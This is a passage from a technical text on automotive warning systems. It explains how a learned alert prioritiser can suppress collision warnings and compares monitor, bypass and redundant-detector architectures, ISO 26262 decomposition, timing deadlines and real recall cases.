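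The collision-notice application uses a *reaction ratio*, the number of notices to which the driver reacts divided by the number given. This is easy to measure, but it can rise without the driver reacting to any more hazards. If a driver reacts to 60 of 100 notices, the ratio is 60 per cent. If the system drops 30 of the notices he ignored, the ratio rises to 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent. Those 30 may have included the ones he most needed to notice.

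Giving notices later could also raise the ratio. A hazard is more obvious one second before impact than three seconds before, so more drivers will react, including some who would have braked without a notice. The application covers both timing and intensity, so a designer would need to measure whether drivers avoid the hazard, not only whether they react.

### Balancing nuisance, progress and risk

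A University of York paper, *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving*, combines the competing aims in one calculation. Its example is an automated lane-keeping system that drives at up to 60 km/h and sometimes asks the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. To avoid such stops, the system can alert an inattentive driver early or slow down to allow more time to respond.

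The system uses a learned model, a neural network called DeepTake, to estimate how attentive the driver is. Glasses track the driver's eyes, and a smartwatch measures heart rate and sweating. DeepTake uses these readings and data from the car to predict whether the driver would respond to a request to take over, how quickly and how well. Its accuracy on these three predictions was 96, 93 and 83 per cent, respectively. The system combines the predictions with the car's speed to class the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive.

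A fixed table then determines what the car does. If the driver is attentive, the car turns off the alerts and returns to its normal speed. Otherwise the table gives a new setting. In the worked example, the car has two alerts, each on or off, and two speeds, giving eight settings. The table needs 16 entries, one for each current setting at each of the two lower levels of attentiveness. With eight choices for each entry, there are 8¹⁶ possible tables, about 280 trillion.

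To compare them, the team represents the driver and the car as a *continuous-time Markov chain*, a set of states with a rate for each possible move between them. For example, a controller that takes half a second on average to act has a rate of two per second. Nuisance depends on which alerts are on, progress depends on the car's speed, and risk depends on both the speed and the driver's attentiveness. A minimum-risk manoeuvre also carries its own risk. Software can then calculate the expected total of each quantity over a drive.

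A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better candidates, searches for *Pareto-optimal* tables. A table is Pareto-optimal if no other table improves on it in one respect without doing worse in another. For a four-hour drive, the search took 99 seconds on a small desktop computer and produced a range of tables, some with less nuisance and others with less risk or faster progress.

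These results come from a model of driver behaviour. Rates for the controller are easy to obtain, but the rates at which drivers lose and regain attention have to come from studies. The team found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. They had yet to run a simulator trial of the complete system, so the paper does not establish that the chosen alerts keep real drivers attentive.

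A table that never alerts the driver scores zero for nuisance, so at least one such table is Pareto-optimal, however much risk it carries. A maker can exclude it by setting a risk limit that every table must meet before comparing tables on nuisance.

The York design has an advantage for safety engineers. Although a neural network estimates attentiveness, the table always gives the same response to the same state, and they can inspect all 16 entries. The team accepts the network's errors because the lane-keeping system can keep the car safe without the driver. The driver of an ordinary car has no such fallback, so the same accuracy would not justify letting the network withhold a collision warning.

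### How a model learns to stay silent

Nobody has to want a warning suppressed for a model to suppress it. Suppose the model estimates a probability p that a hazard is real. Missing a real hazard costs C_m, a false alarm costs C_f, and a correct choice costs nothing. The expected cost of silence is p × C_m, and the expected cost of an alert is (1 − p) × C_f. The alert is the cheaper choice when

p × C_m > (1 − p) × C_f

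which rearranges to

p > C_f / (C_f + C_m).

If a missed hazard is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for an alert is a hazard probability of 1 / (1 + 99), or 1 per cent. The model should then alert the driver even when it estimates that a hazard is unlikely.

The rule works only if the probability is *calibrated*, meaning that about 4 per cent of the cases rated at 4 per cent are real hazards. If heavy spray half hides a vehicle ahead on 1,000 occasions and the hazard is real on 40 of them, the correct probability is 4 per cent, so the model should alert the driver each time. The 960 false alarms would produce a loss of 960 units, while silence would produce a loss of 40 × 99, or 3,960.

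Now suppose the model was trained mostly on data from dry roads and estimates the probability at 0.5 per cent. This is below the threshold, so it issues no alerts in any of the 1,000 moments and the driver gets none of the 40 warnings. Under the model's estimate, silence has a lower expected penalty than alerting, 495 compared with 995.

Setting the wrong penalty for an error has the same effect as estimating the wrong probability. If the system treats each dismissed alert as evidence of annoyance, it may gradually raise the penalty for a false alarm from 1 to 5. The threshold then becomes 5 / (5 + 99), or 4.8 per cent, so the system issues no alert when the model estimates a probability of 4 per cent, even if the model is perfectly calibrated.

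Drivers who hear 24 false alarms for each real hazard might stop listening, so a higher threshold might save more lives. The calculation should therefore include drivers' reactions to false alarms. This possibility is also a reason to choose deliberately how much weight a missed hazard gets relative to a false alarm, and to review that choice. Engineers who set a fixed time-to-collision threshold also trade missed hazards against false alarms, but their choice does not change while the car is in use.

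Rare events make calibration harder. If one in 1,000 collision alerts in the training data precedes a real emergency, a model that suppresses every alert is right 99.9 per cent of the time. Engineers can give the emergencies more weight in training, but this distorts the model's probabilities, which they then have to recalibrate. The weighting also adds no new examples. If a test set contains 20 emergencies and the model catches every one, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

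Feedback from drivers adds a bias. Drivers may dismiss a lane-departure alert because it was false, because they had already noticed the drift or because they dislike the sound. A model that treats every dismissal as evidence against the alert will give it less often. Once the model stops giving the alert, it gets no more feedback that might bring the alert back. The system could sound the alert occasionally to keep learning. This is harmless for parking offers, but for collision warnings it would leave drivers without a warning in some emergencies.

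Conditions also change after training, which engineers call *distribution shift*. A car sold in a warm country may end up in a snowy one, or a parent may lend it to a newly licensed teenager. If the model has learned that the parent always checks the blind spot, it may give the teenager too few alerts. Its confidence may not drop, because its inputs may not show that the driver has changed.

*Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* describes a partial remedy that was still under development. The team identifies in advance the ranges of sensor readings for which the network's predictions are robust. When a reading falls outside those ranges, the system treats the driver as less attentive than the network predicts, which leads to more alerts. This helps with unfamiliar readings, but not with the teenager if his readings look like his parent's.

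## Separating protected warnings from the learned prioritiser

Better training can make a learned prioritiser's mistakes rarer, but nobody can show that it has removed them all. Engineers can instead connect the components so that a mistake cannot affect a protected warning. In the opening example, the car is three seconds from hitting the slower car ahead. The trigger condition for a collision warning is met, but the prioritiser outputs −1, which means "do not present". The way the components are connected determines whether the driver still hears the warning. The four arrangements below apply general safety engineering to this case.

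### One collision warning by four routes

The simplest arrangement puts the prioritiser *in series* with every alert, so signals run from detector to prioritiser to loudspeaker. The −1 stops the warning, and the driver hears nothing. Other wrong outputs could play the tone two seconds late or at half volume, and a frozen program would silence it just as a −1 does. Liu and Kim's patent, which only partly exempts collisions, comes close to this arrangement.

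Engineers can keep that order and add a deterministic checker between the prioritiser and the loudspeaker. The checker receives the prioritiser's output and, over a separate line, the detector's trigger. If the trigger is present but the output lacks a full-strength collision tone, the checker plays the tone itself. A wrong output can then delay the warning by at most the time the checker waits for the prioritiser. If it waits a tenth of a second, the gap to the car ahead shrinks by another 1.5 metres.

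The separate line from the detector is essential because the prioritiser's most dangerous failure is to output no warning when one is needed. A steering checker can inspect each command as it arrives, but a checker connected only to the prioritiser would have nothing to inspect when a warning was missing.

A *bypass path* removes the wait by sending the trigger straight to the monitor, which starts the tone by fixed rules. The prioritiser receives a copy of the trigger so that it can hold back the phone call and the exit prompt, but its output isn't used to start the warning, so the −1 has no effect. A wrong output could still make another sound play at the same time, so the bypass path also needs precedence at the loudspeaker.

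These three arrangements depend on one detector. If glare hides the car ahead from the camera, the bypass path has no trigger to carry. The fourth arrangement adds a second detector with its own sensor and warning path, such as a radar that uses a simple rule about distance and closing speed and is wired to a separate buzzer. Neither the −1 nor a miss by the camera's neural network can silence that buzzer.

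Researchers have built such a second detector for automated braking. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, use one that groups lidar points by their geometry, without a neural network. An obstacle at distance x is certain to be found if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With illustrative values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find an obstacle 0.7 metres high only within 50 metres. That distance limits the speed at which the car can be sure of stopping. The guarantee assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, but a pedestrian crossing the road falls outside it.

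### Where the arrangements come from

The checker and the bypass path both borrow from *Simplex*, an architecture that the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered to let engineers safely test complex new controllers on critical equipment. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, describe its three parts: a high-performance controller without a safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe controller when danger is near. They tried it with neural networks controlling an inverted pendulum and a small rover, and found that the fallback helped prevent failures caused by the networks.

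Simplex is still a common starting point for supervising learned components. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on it because testing and verification before release cannot cover everything. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a variant, Black-Box Simplex, that works even when engineers cannot access the internals of the supervised controller.

In a *doer/checker* design, one component does the task and a simpler one approves or blocks the result. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) lists other names for the checker, such as "safety bag" and "safety kernel", and identifies simplicity as a key characteristic because it makes high reliability achievable. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) proposes a runtime monitor for autonomous cars. The monitor, sensor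 hardware and low-level controls together form a small trusted base for the safety of the whole car.

Production cars already use a layered form of this idea. German carmakers developed the *E-Gas* monitoring concept for engines in which a motor, rather than a cable from the pedal, opens the throttle. Level 1 controls the engine. Level 2 makes a separate, simpler estimate of the engine's torque and compares it with the torque that the pedal position permits. Level 3 checks the computer itself, using a separate circuit that sends test questions to the processor and cuts power to the throttle motor if the answers are wrong or late. In an alert system, level 1 would be the prioritiser, level 2 the deterministic monitor, and level 3 a watchdog that checks the monitor's computer.

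In *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving*, Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) extend Simplex to self-driving cars. A nominal channel drives while a simpler supervisor channel, with some sensors of its own, watches for critical errors and can take over to bring the car to a safe condition. The supervisor covers hardware failures and design errors in the nominal channel. The team leaves open whether it can also make up for weak perception, since a simpler and more cautious detector may report obstacles that aren't there. That question matters for the fourth arrangement, which is meant to catch what the first detector misses.

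*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves that a checker's guarantee can hold for any learned component, even a hostile one. The checker must define a set of permitted outputs that contains no unsafe ones, without relying on what the learned component proposes. The learned component must have no route to the actuator except through the checker, and a certified fallback must be ready. The paper calls the rule about routes "no bypass". The bypass path described above goes around the prioritiser, not the checker, so it doesn't break this rule.

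Wan and colleagues also give a reason to prefer fixed rules to statistical tests. Suppose a test wrongly accepts 5 per cent of unsafe outputs, and the prioritiser submits another unsafe ranking after each rejection. If the errors are independent, the chance that an unsafe ranking gets through is 40 per cent within ten attempts (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 92 per cent within fifty. A fixed rule such as "the output must contain the collision tone at full volume" rejects every ranking that lacks the tone, however many the prioritiser submits. The remaining risk is that the system misjudges what is on the road.

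### Silence is not a safe fallback

A supervisor for steering or braking needs a safe action to fall back on. E-Gas can cut the engine's power, and an automated car can usually stop, although Törngren and colleagues note that stopping in a tunnel or the fast lane can be dangerous. For many assistance functions, the fallback is to switch the function off. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard tacitly assumes the vehicle is safe once the function is off.

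That assumption fails when the driver needs a warning. A collision-warning system that goes quiet after detecting an internal fault has the same effect as a prioritiser that outputs −1, so the fallback must be the warning itself, in its standard form and at full strength. The third E-Gas level needs a similar change. If the watchdog detects that the monitor's computer has stopped, cutting the power would leave the driver with no warning, so a small separate circuit should take over the most urgent tones. Switching the function off and lighting a telltale is acceptable only if that circuit fails too.

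Warnings are easier to supervise in other respects. Only one controller can steer at a time, and Nesti and colleagues caution that switching back and forth between two can make a machine unstable. Two warning paths can be active together without that problem. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum monitor had to estimate the states from which the safe controller could still recover, whereas a warning monitor needs only a trigger and a time limit. A needless tone does less harm than a needless emergency stop, so the monitor can act on weaker evidence, provided false alarms stay rare enough for drivers to keep heeding warnings.

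In Bansal and colleagues' refinement of Simplex, the safety layer can reject a plan, send its constraints to the learned planner and request a new plan before it overrides the planner. This suits warnings poorly, because waiting for a second ranking would use up part of the driver's three seconds. A warning monitor should play the tone first and let the prioritiser rearrange the other alerts afterwards.

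### Counting the missed warnings

Suppose drivers need a collision warning in 10,000 emergencies. The detector misses 1 per cent of them, and the prioritiser wrongly suppresses 2 per cent of the warnings it receives. Both rates are illustrative.

In the series arrangement, the detector misses 100 emergencies. The prioritiser then suppresses 2 per cent of the other 9,900, which is 198, so drivers get no warning in 298 emergencies, or 2.98 per cent. In general, two components in series with failure rates f₁ and f₂ fail at a combined rate of f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂. Subtracting f₁f₂ avoids counting twice the emergencies in which both would have failed.

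A bypass path eliminates the 198 suppressions but not the detector's 100 misses. A checker has the same effect if it catches every suppression. If it fails to catch 1% of them, drivers miss about two more warnings.

On its own, a second path that misses 5 per cent of emergencies would be worse than the series path. But if the vehicle has both, the driver goes without a warning only when both fail. If their failures are independent, that happens in 2.98 per cent × 5 per cent, or about 0.15 per cent, of emergencies.

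| Arrangement | What one wrong prioritiser output can do | Missed warnings per 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| Series | Suppress, delay or weaken the warning | 298 |
| Series with a faultless checker | Delay the warning by the checker's waiting time | 100 |
| Bypass path | Nothing, if the warning has precedence at the loudspeaker | 100 |
| Series plus an independent second path | Silence the first path only | 15 |
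| Bypass path plus an independent second path | Nothing, on the same condition | 5 |

The last two figures depend heavily on the two paths failing independently. Suppose that in 50 of the 10,000 emergencies, wet snow covers both sensors and neither path gives a warning, while the overall miss rates stay at 2.98 and 5 per cent. In the other 9,950 emergencies, the first path misses 248 and the second misses 450, and by chance both miss the same emergency about 11 times. Drivers then miss about 61 warnings instead of 15. If the second path failed in every emergency where the first failed, drivers would miss 298 warnings, the same number as without a second path.

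Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, and it can happen even when the sensors are of different kinds. *WIP*, a position paper on vehicle architecture by Shoker, Yasmin and Esteves-Verissimo, recounts a 2016 crash in Florida in which a Tesla passed beneath a trailer crossing the road and the car's forward-collision warning gave no alert. Tesla said that the camera had failed to pick out the white trailer against a bright sky, and that the radar had filtered it out as an overhead sign to prevent false braking.

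Two identical copies of a program offer even less protection against design errors, because both contain the same ones. According to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical engineering, such errors are the main common-cause concern based on experience in nuclear plants, and the established defence is to design the copies differently. Törngren and colleagues note that US aviation guidance discourages relying mainly on separately written versions of a program because the benefit is hard to measure. A maker should therefore run both paths on the same recorded emergencies and count how many both miss, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

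A shared input can also undo the separation. If the monitor and the prioritiser both rely on the cabin camera's estimate of the driver's attention, one wrong estimate can silence the warning. Let f₁ be the chance that a fault in the supervised component affects the car's behaviour, and f₃ the chance that a fault in the shared input corrupts the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues prove that when both the input and the supervised component are faulty, the fault gets through with probability f₁ × f₃. If f₁ and f₃ are both one half, this happens in one case in four, compared with none without the shared input.

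Bansal and colleagues let their safety layer use the learned lane detector because its output does not feed the obstacle detector. But both detectors use the same sensors, so dirt on a shared camera could impair both at once. The proof does not cover this case because it assumes that the sensors work.

### Dividing the safety requirement

The calculation counts missed warnings, but ISO 26262 also specifies how rigorously engineers must develop each part. If the hazard analysis gives the collision warning ASIL B, as assumed earlier, the prioritiser inherits that level in the series arrangement.

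*ASIL decomposition* lets engineers replace one requirement with two redundant ones at lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits:

- ASIL D into C and A, or into B and B
- ASIL C into B and A
- ASIL B into A and A
- any level into the same level and QM

Engineers keep the original level in brackets, so A(B) marks a part developed to ASIL A for a requirement that began as ASIL B.

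Splitting ASIL B into B and QM suits the bypass path. The monitor must meet the full ASIL B and the prioritiser only QM(B), so the safety argument depends on the monitor. A manufacturer can then retrain the prioritiser without redoing that argument, as long as the two remain separate.

Splitting ASIL B into two ASIL A requirements suits a system with a second detector. *A Compositional Approach to Creating Architecture Frameworks* (2022) gives an emergency braking example in which a camera and its detection algorithm might not achieve ASIL B. The designers add a lidar with its own detection algorithm, and each redundant part then needs only ASIL A(B). A learned detector would still have to meet ASIL A, which isn't trivial.

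Either split requires that each part can meet the original requirement alone and that the two are sufficiently independent. Two parts in series don't meet the first condition, because the driver gets no warning if either one fails. Decomposition also leaves the targets for random hardware failures unchanged, so it cannot justify using a less reliable chip.

The standard distinguishes independence from *freedom from interference*. Freedom from interference means that a fault in one component cannot spread to another and make it violate a safety requirement. For example, a prioritiser that overwrites the monitor's memory interferes with the monitor. Independence also rules out failures with a common cause, such as a failed power supply that stops both. If programs with different ASILs share a computer without freedom from interference, engineers must develop all of them to the highest ASIL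 among them.

### What a shared computer puts at risk

Older cars had much of this separation because their functions ran on separate computers. Liotou, Tzelalidou and Christodoulou (2026) report in *The Rise of the Software-Defined Vehicle* that an advanced car of this kind may have over 100 control units, each tied to particular functions. A *software-defined vehicle* moves these functions onto a few powerful computers and receives updates over the air. The prioritiser and the monitor may then run on the same chip. Integrity levels restrict such sharing. *Shedding Light onto Safety Integrity Level and Basic Software Constraints* (2026) lists three constraints, which cover which functions may share a controller, where each task may run and how memory must be isolated.

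The table below applies general engineering practice to seven resources.

| Resource | How sharing can defeat the warning | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The prioritiser overwrites the monitor's trigger threshold | Hardware that blocks writes outside each program's own area |
| Processor time | The model occupies the processor and the monitor runs late | A reserved core or guaranteed time slots |
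| Power | A voltage dip restarts the whole computer | A separately supplied warning circuit |
| Clock | A slow clock makes a late warning appear punctual | A watchdog with its own clock |
| Communication | Other messages crowd out the trigger on a shared network | Reserved bandwidth or a dedicated wire, with checks for lost messages |
| Configuration data | An update to the prioritiser shortens the list of protected warnings | A separate, signed file that the prioritiser cannot write to |
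| Sensors | Dirt on one camera affects both detectors | A second sensor of a different kind |

Processor time is a particular problem with neural networks. Nesti and colleagues explain that graphics processors shorten a network's average response time but make individual delays vary widely, especially when several networks share one processor. Programs also compete for caches and memory connections. The team addresses these conflicts with a *hypervisor*, a thin layer of software that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines. One machine runs the neural network under Linux, and another runs the safety functions under a real-time operating system. The hypervisor also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth.

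This design protects memory and processor time, but both machines still run on one chip. If they share its power supply and clock, a fault in the supply or the clock can stop both the network and the safety functions. A small external circuit like the one at the third level of E-Gas would cover that case.

Another approach is to share the graphics processor by giving the larger networks to the estimates that matter most for safety, as Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026) do in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*. In a racing simulator, this kept the car closer to its intended path than some allocations that used more computing power. However, it improves the estimates without isolating anything, so it is better to write a monitor that needs no graphics processor.

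Configuration data needs the same care as hardware because a setting can switch off a backup. Shoker and colleagues report that emergency braking and driver monitoring were disabled in the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The prioritiser must therefore not be able to change any setting that disables the monitor or the second path.

No rule in the monitor can make up for missing sensor data. Suppose that in strong glare the camera delivers the same image whether or not a pedestrian is present. A monitor that warns on 90 per cent of such images detects 90 per cent of the pedestrians, but also gives a false alarm on 90 per cent of the empty roads. If it warns on only 10 per cent, false alarms fall to 10 per cent, but it misses 90 per cent of the pedestrians. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate add up to 100 per cent in both cases. Wan and colleagues prove a general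 form of this limit, in which the sum of the two error rates can fall only to the extent that the observations differ between the two situations. A second sensor helps if its readings differ between those situations.

### Cost, duplicates and disagreement

Redundant parts add expense and take up space. Nesti and colleagues put everything on one chip because separate platforms can be too large, heavy or power-hungry for an autonomous system. Vyas and Xu (2024), in *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles*, add that redundancy makes a system more complex and introduces new points of failure. But a bypass path may need only a small program and a protected connection, and in the example it prevents 198 of the 298 missed warnings. A second detector costs much more and prevents 95 of the remaining 100 if it is independent. It makes sense to start with the bypass path and reserve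 second detectors for the warnings that are most likely to lead to a death if missed.

Many cars already have both a camera and a radar, so the second path may not need a new sensor. This works only if the first detector can work without the radar, because if it fuses both signals, a faulty radar can affect both paths.

Two paths can also produce two warnings for the same hazard. A driver who hears the monitor's tone and then the prioritiser's version half a second later may think there is a second hazard. With a bypass path, the maker can prevent this by blocking the prioritiser from playing protected warnings. With two detectors, a fixed rule can merge triggers that arrive close together. The rule must not discard the second trigger until the first warning has started to sound, because otherwise a failure in the first path could silence both.

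Disagreement is harder to settle because two components cannot form a majority. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the warning then fails whenever either path does. With the rates above, the miss rate becomes 1 − 0.9702 × 0.95, or 7.8 per cent, more than twice that of the series path alone. Shoker and colleagues describe a fatal crash in China in 2016 in which a Tesla, whose system acted only when the camera and radar agreed, hit a street sweeper without braking. They list an ignored radar detection among the potential causes.

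A protected warning is safer if either path can issue it and neither can block the other. The driver then gets the false alarms of both paths, which can be troublesome. An earlier version of the design by Bansal and colleagues, for example, braked for obstacles anywhere in its field of view, including those in other lanes. A maker can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence before the second path warns alone, but that path will then miss more emergencies. If its miss rate rose from 5 to 20 per cent, drivers would get no warning in about 60 of 10,000 emergencies instead of 15, which is still only about a fifth of the 298 missed with the series path alone.

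## The monitor's rules and deadlines

The deterministic monitor needs exact rules for what to do when it receives the trigger for a protected warning. The algorithm below is an inference from general safety engineering. It handles one type of warning, such as the forward-collision warning, and the monitor runs a separate copy for each type on the protected list.

1. Read the trigger. Many times a second, the monitor reads the detector's output and its time stamp. If the output is missing or too old, the monitor treats the detector as failed and lights a telltale.

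2. Start a timer as soon as the trigger appears.

3. Check the presentation. The monitor looks for evidence from the loudspeaker and the screen that the warning has begun at full strength. An output from the prioritiser that requests the warning doesn't count as evidence.

4. Force the warning if that evidence has not arrived by a set limit.

5. Hold the warning until a fixed release condition comes true.

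6. Log the trigger, the prioritiser's output, the time the warning began and whether the monitor had to force it.

With a bypass path, the monitor starts the warning itself at step 2, so steps 3 and 4 guard against a dead loudspeaker or a stuck amplifier. "Force" here means switching to a backup sounder. With a checker in series, the prioritiser can present the warning first, and step 4 also covers an output of −1.

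A good release condition for step 5 is that the tone has lasted at least one second and the time to collision has stayed above 4.5 seconds for half a second. If the warning instead starts when the time to collision falls below 4 seconds and stops when it rises above 4, small errors in the radar reading can switch the tone on and off several times a second. Stopping the tone when the driver touches the brake would also be a poor choice, because a light touch may not prevent the crash.

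### The deadline as a formula

Engineers can write the central requirement in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for how measured signals must behave over time:

G(trigger → F[0,D] presented)

The formula requires the warning to be present within D seconds whenever the detector reports the hazard. G stands for "globally" and means that the rest of the formula must hold at every moment of the drive. "Trigger" is true while the detector reports the hazard. The arrow means "implies", so the formula requires nothing when there is no trigger. F stands for "finally", and F[0,D] means "at some moment between now and D seconds from now". "Presented" is true while the driver is getting the warning.

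Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, use the same pattern as a template for any timed response. In one of their examples, whenever a pedestrian is within 30 metres, the detector's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second. They generate the monitor's code automatically from such formulas. The code has to store only as much history as the longest time limit covers, so a monitor that takes 100 readings a second with a limit of a quarter of a second stores about 25 readings for each signal.

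The formula as it stands has a loophole, because a click from the loudspeaker would satisfy it. Adding a minimum duration M closes the loophole:

G(trigger → F[0,D] G[0,M] presented)

The warning must now begin within D seconds and last for at least M.

"Presented" also needs a numerical definition. For the US collision warning, it could mean a sound at least 15 decibels above the cabin noise, the minimum in Standard 127. Signal temporal logic can also give the margin by which a signal passes or fails. A tone 18 decibels above the noise passes by 3 decibels, while a tone that a "quiet cabin" setting has reduced to 12 decibels above it fails by 3. With this definition, the monitor detects a weakened warning as well as a missing one.

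A monitor that only checks the formula reports a violation after D seconds, when the warning is already late. To enforce the deadline, a monitor must act before D seconds have passed. If the backup sounder takes 50 milliseconds to start, the limit in step 4 must be at least 50 milliseconds shorter than D.

### A deadline at 100 km/h

The value of D depends on the hazard and the driver. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) approaches a stationary car at the end of a queue. The maker has set the collision warning to trigger at a time to collision of 4 seconds, which at this speed is a distance of 111 metres. The driver takes 1.5 seconds to start braking and then slows at 7 m/s², close to an emergency stop.

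Let T be the time to collision at the trigger, r the driver's reaction time, v the speed and a the braking rate. The braking distance is v²/2a, which the car would cover in v/2a seconds at its original speed. For a stationary obstacle, the longest delay that still lets the driver stop in time is therefore

T − r − v/2a = 4 − 1.5 − 1.98 = 0.52 seconds.

The maker rounds this down and sets a warning deadline of 500 milliseconds. Sensing and processing take half of that time. The figures in this table are illustrative.

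| Event | Time since the trigger condition occurred | Distance to the stopped car |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision falls to 4 seconds | 0 | 111 m |
| Radar and camera complete their measurements | 100 ms | 108 m |
| Detector confirms the hazard and sends the trigger | 250 ms | 104 m |
| Latest permitted start of the warning | 500 ms | 97 m |
| Driver begins to brake | 2 s | 56 m |
| Car stops | 6 s | about 0.5 m |

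The monitor's timer starts at the third row, so D is 250 milliseconds. Using the whole 500 milliseconds in the formula would allow the warning to come up to 250 milliseconds late without any violation. The time stamp on the trigger lets the monitor shorten the limit further when a busy network has delayed the message.

If the prioritiser delays the warning until a spoken navigation prompt ends, 300 milliseconds after the deadline, the car travels another 8.3 metres in that time. If the driver reacts and brakes as before, and automatic braking does not intervene, the car hits the stationary one at about 38 km/h. In the opening example, where the car ahead is moving, the same delay would shorten the gap by only 4.5 metres, because the gap closes at 15 metres per second.

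For a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react, the formula gives a negative number, so even an instant warning would come too late for the driver to stop. The trigger would have to move out to about 5 seconds to restore the same allowance. An earlier trigger produces more false alarms, so the maker also has to decide how slow a reaction the warning must allow for when choosing the deadline.

### Two protected warnings at once

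A driver who sees the queue late may swerve instead of braking as a motorcycle comes up in the next lane. The collision warning and the lane-change warning, both protected, then trigger at the same time.

Suppose each tone lasts one second and must start within 250 milliseconds, and the car has one loudspeaker for warnings. If the collision tone plays first, the lane-change tone starts at least 750 milliseconds late, and vice versa. If the monitor plays both together, each may mask the other. No schedule can satisfy both formulas, even if every component works perfectly.

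The maker has to resolve this conflict in the specification by ranking the requirements and rewriting the lower-ranked one to match. For example, the lane-change warning must always appear as a light in the door mirror within 250 milliseconds, and its tone must follow within 250 milliseconds of the end of any collision tone if the motorcycle is still there. A vibrating seat or steering wheel would also help, because it doesn't compete for the loudspeaker.

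Ordering warnings by time to impact is unreliable because the estimates fluctuate. If one hazard is 2.0 seconds away and the other 2.1, measurement errors may swap their order several times a second, and the driver would hear fragments of both tones. A fixed order by type of warning avoids this but is sometimes wrong. For example, a stopped car 3.9 seconds ahead would outrank a motorcycle half a second from the door. A compromise is to split each type into two bands, such as more and less than 1.5 seconds to impact, and fix the order of the bands. A warning that has moved into the urgent band stays there until it ends. Engineers can still check every row of such a table.

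In the US field test of combined warnings, warnings rarely overlapped. Ordinary driving will therefore seldom expose a bad priority order, which is a reason to settle the order at the design stage.

### Faults in stored state

Fixed rules can suppress a warning too. In February 2022, Tesla recalled 817,143 cars because a seat-belt chime required by US law could fail to sound. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-045* (2022), the cause was an error in how the software recorded its warnings.

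When a driver started the car without a seat belt, the software sounded the chime and recorded that it had warned the driver. If the driver got out while the chime was still sounding, the software failed to clear this record. Because of that record, the chime did not sound at the next start, and a driver who again left the belt off got only the light on the panel. The chime still worked once the car exceeded 22 km/h, which limited the danger, and Tesla knew of no injuries. A South Korean testing institute found the fault and reported it to the company.

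No learned model was involved. The software behaved deterministically, giving the same output for the same inputs and state, but the state was wrong. Tesla corrected the error with a software update. By April 2025, 797,396 of the cars had received the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Annual Report 22V-045* (2025), leaving almost 20,000 without it.

The monitor also stores state, since it has to track whether a warning is waiting, sounding or finished. One precaution is to label each record with the journey it belongs to, so that "warned on journey 41" has no effect on journey 42. Another is to set a time limit on any state that can hold back a warning, and return the monitor to its starting state when the limit expires.

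The monitor must also keep its own records. If it had relied on Tesla's "already warned" record, it would have accepted the missing chime as correct. A monitor that read only the belt sensor, the start of the journey and the loudspeaker would have detected that the driver was unbelted and no chime had sounded, and would have forced the warning.

### What a monitor of perception can catch

Yang and Wang's runtime monitoring framework, FAME, monitors perception rather than alert ranking. It looks for *silent failures*, in which a neural network gives a wrong answer with high confidence and no error message. They tested it alongside a camera-based pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. The rule was that any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead must keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of the camera's frames.

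In 100 ordinary scenarios, the monitor gave no false alarms. Another 100 scenarios added rain, fog, glare and objects that partly hid the pedestrian. The detector broke the rule in 31 of these, and the monitor caught 29. In one case, low sun blinded the camera for about 1.5 seconds and the detector missed a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor registered that a tracked pedestrian had disappeared without leaving the area.

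The monitor used less than 0.1 per cent of the processor time that the neural network needed. The samples are small, though. Yang and Wang calculate, at 95 per cent confidence, that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 per cent of scenarios. The same kind of calculation for the 31 failures gives a true detection rate between about 79 and 99 per cent. All the scenarios came from one simulator and tested one detector.

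Both misses happened because the detector had classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence, and the rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule that the detector must never label an actual pedestrian a "statue". A simulator can check that rule because it stores what every object really is. A car on the road has no such record, so checking it there would require a second source of information, such as another sensor.

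A monitor of alert ranking has an easier task in one respect. It can observe both the trigger and the sound from the loudspeaker, so it can check whether the system presented a triggered warning without knowing what is really on the road. But the same gap appears one step earlier, at the detector. If the detector classifies the pedestrian as a statue and sends no trigger, the formula still holds, because it requires a warning only after a trigger, and the monitor logs no violation.

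Any fixed rule that takes its input from a learned or statistical model can give the wrong result when the model is wrong, even if the rule works exactly as written. *Managing driving modes in automated driving systems* (Ríos Insua, Caballero and Naveiro, 2021) proposes two fixed thresholds for the forecast probability that a self-driving car will soon leave the conditions it can handle. The car gives a standard warning above the lower threshold and a critical warning above the higher one. If the thresholds were 20 and 50 per cent, and the forecast was 10 per cent when the true probability was 60 per cent, the driver would get no warning instead of a critical one.

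### The Tempe crash

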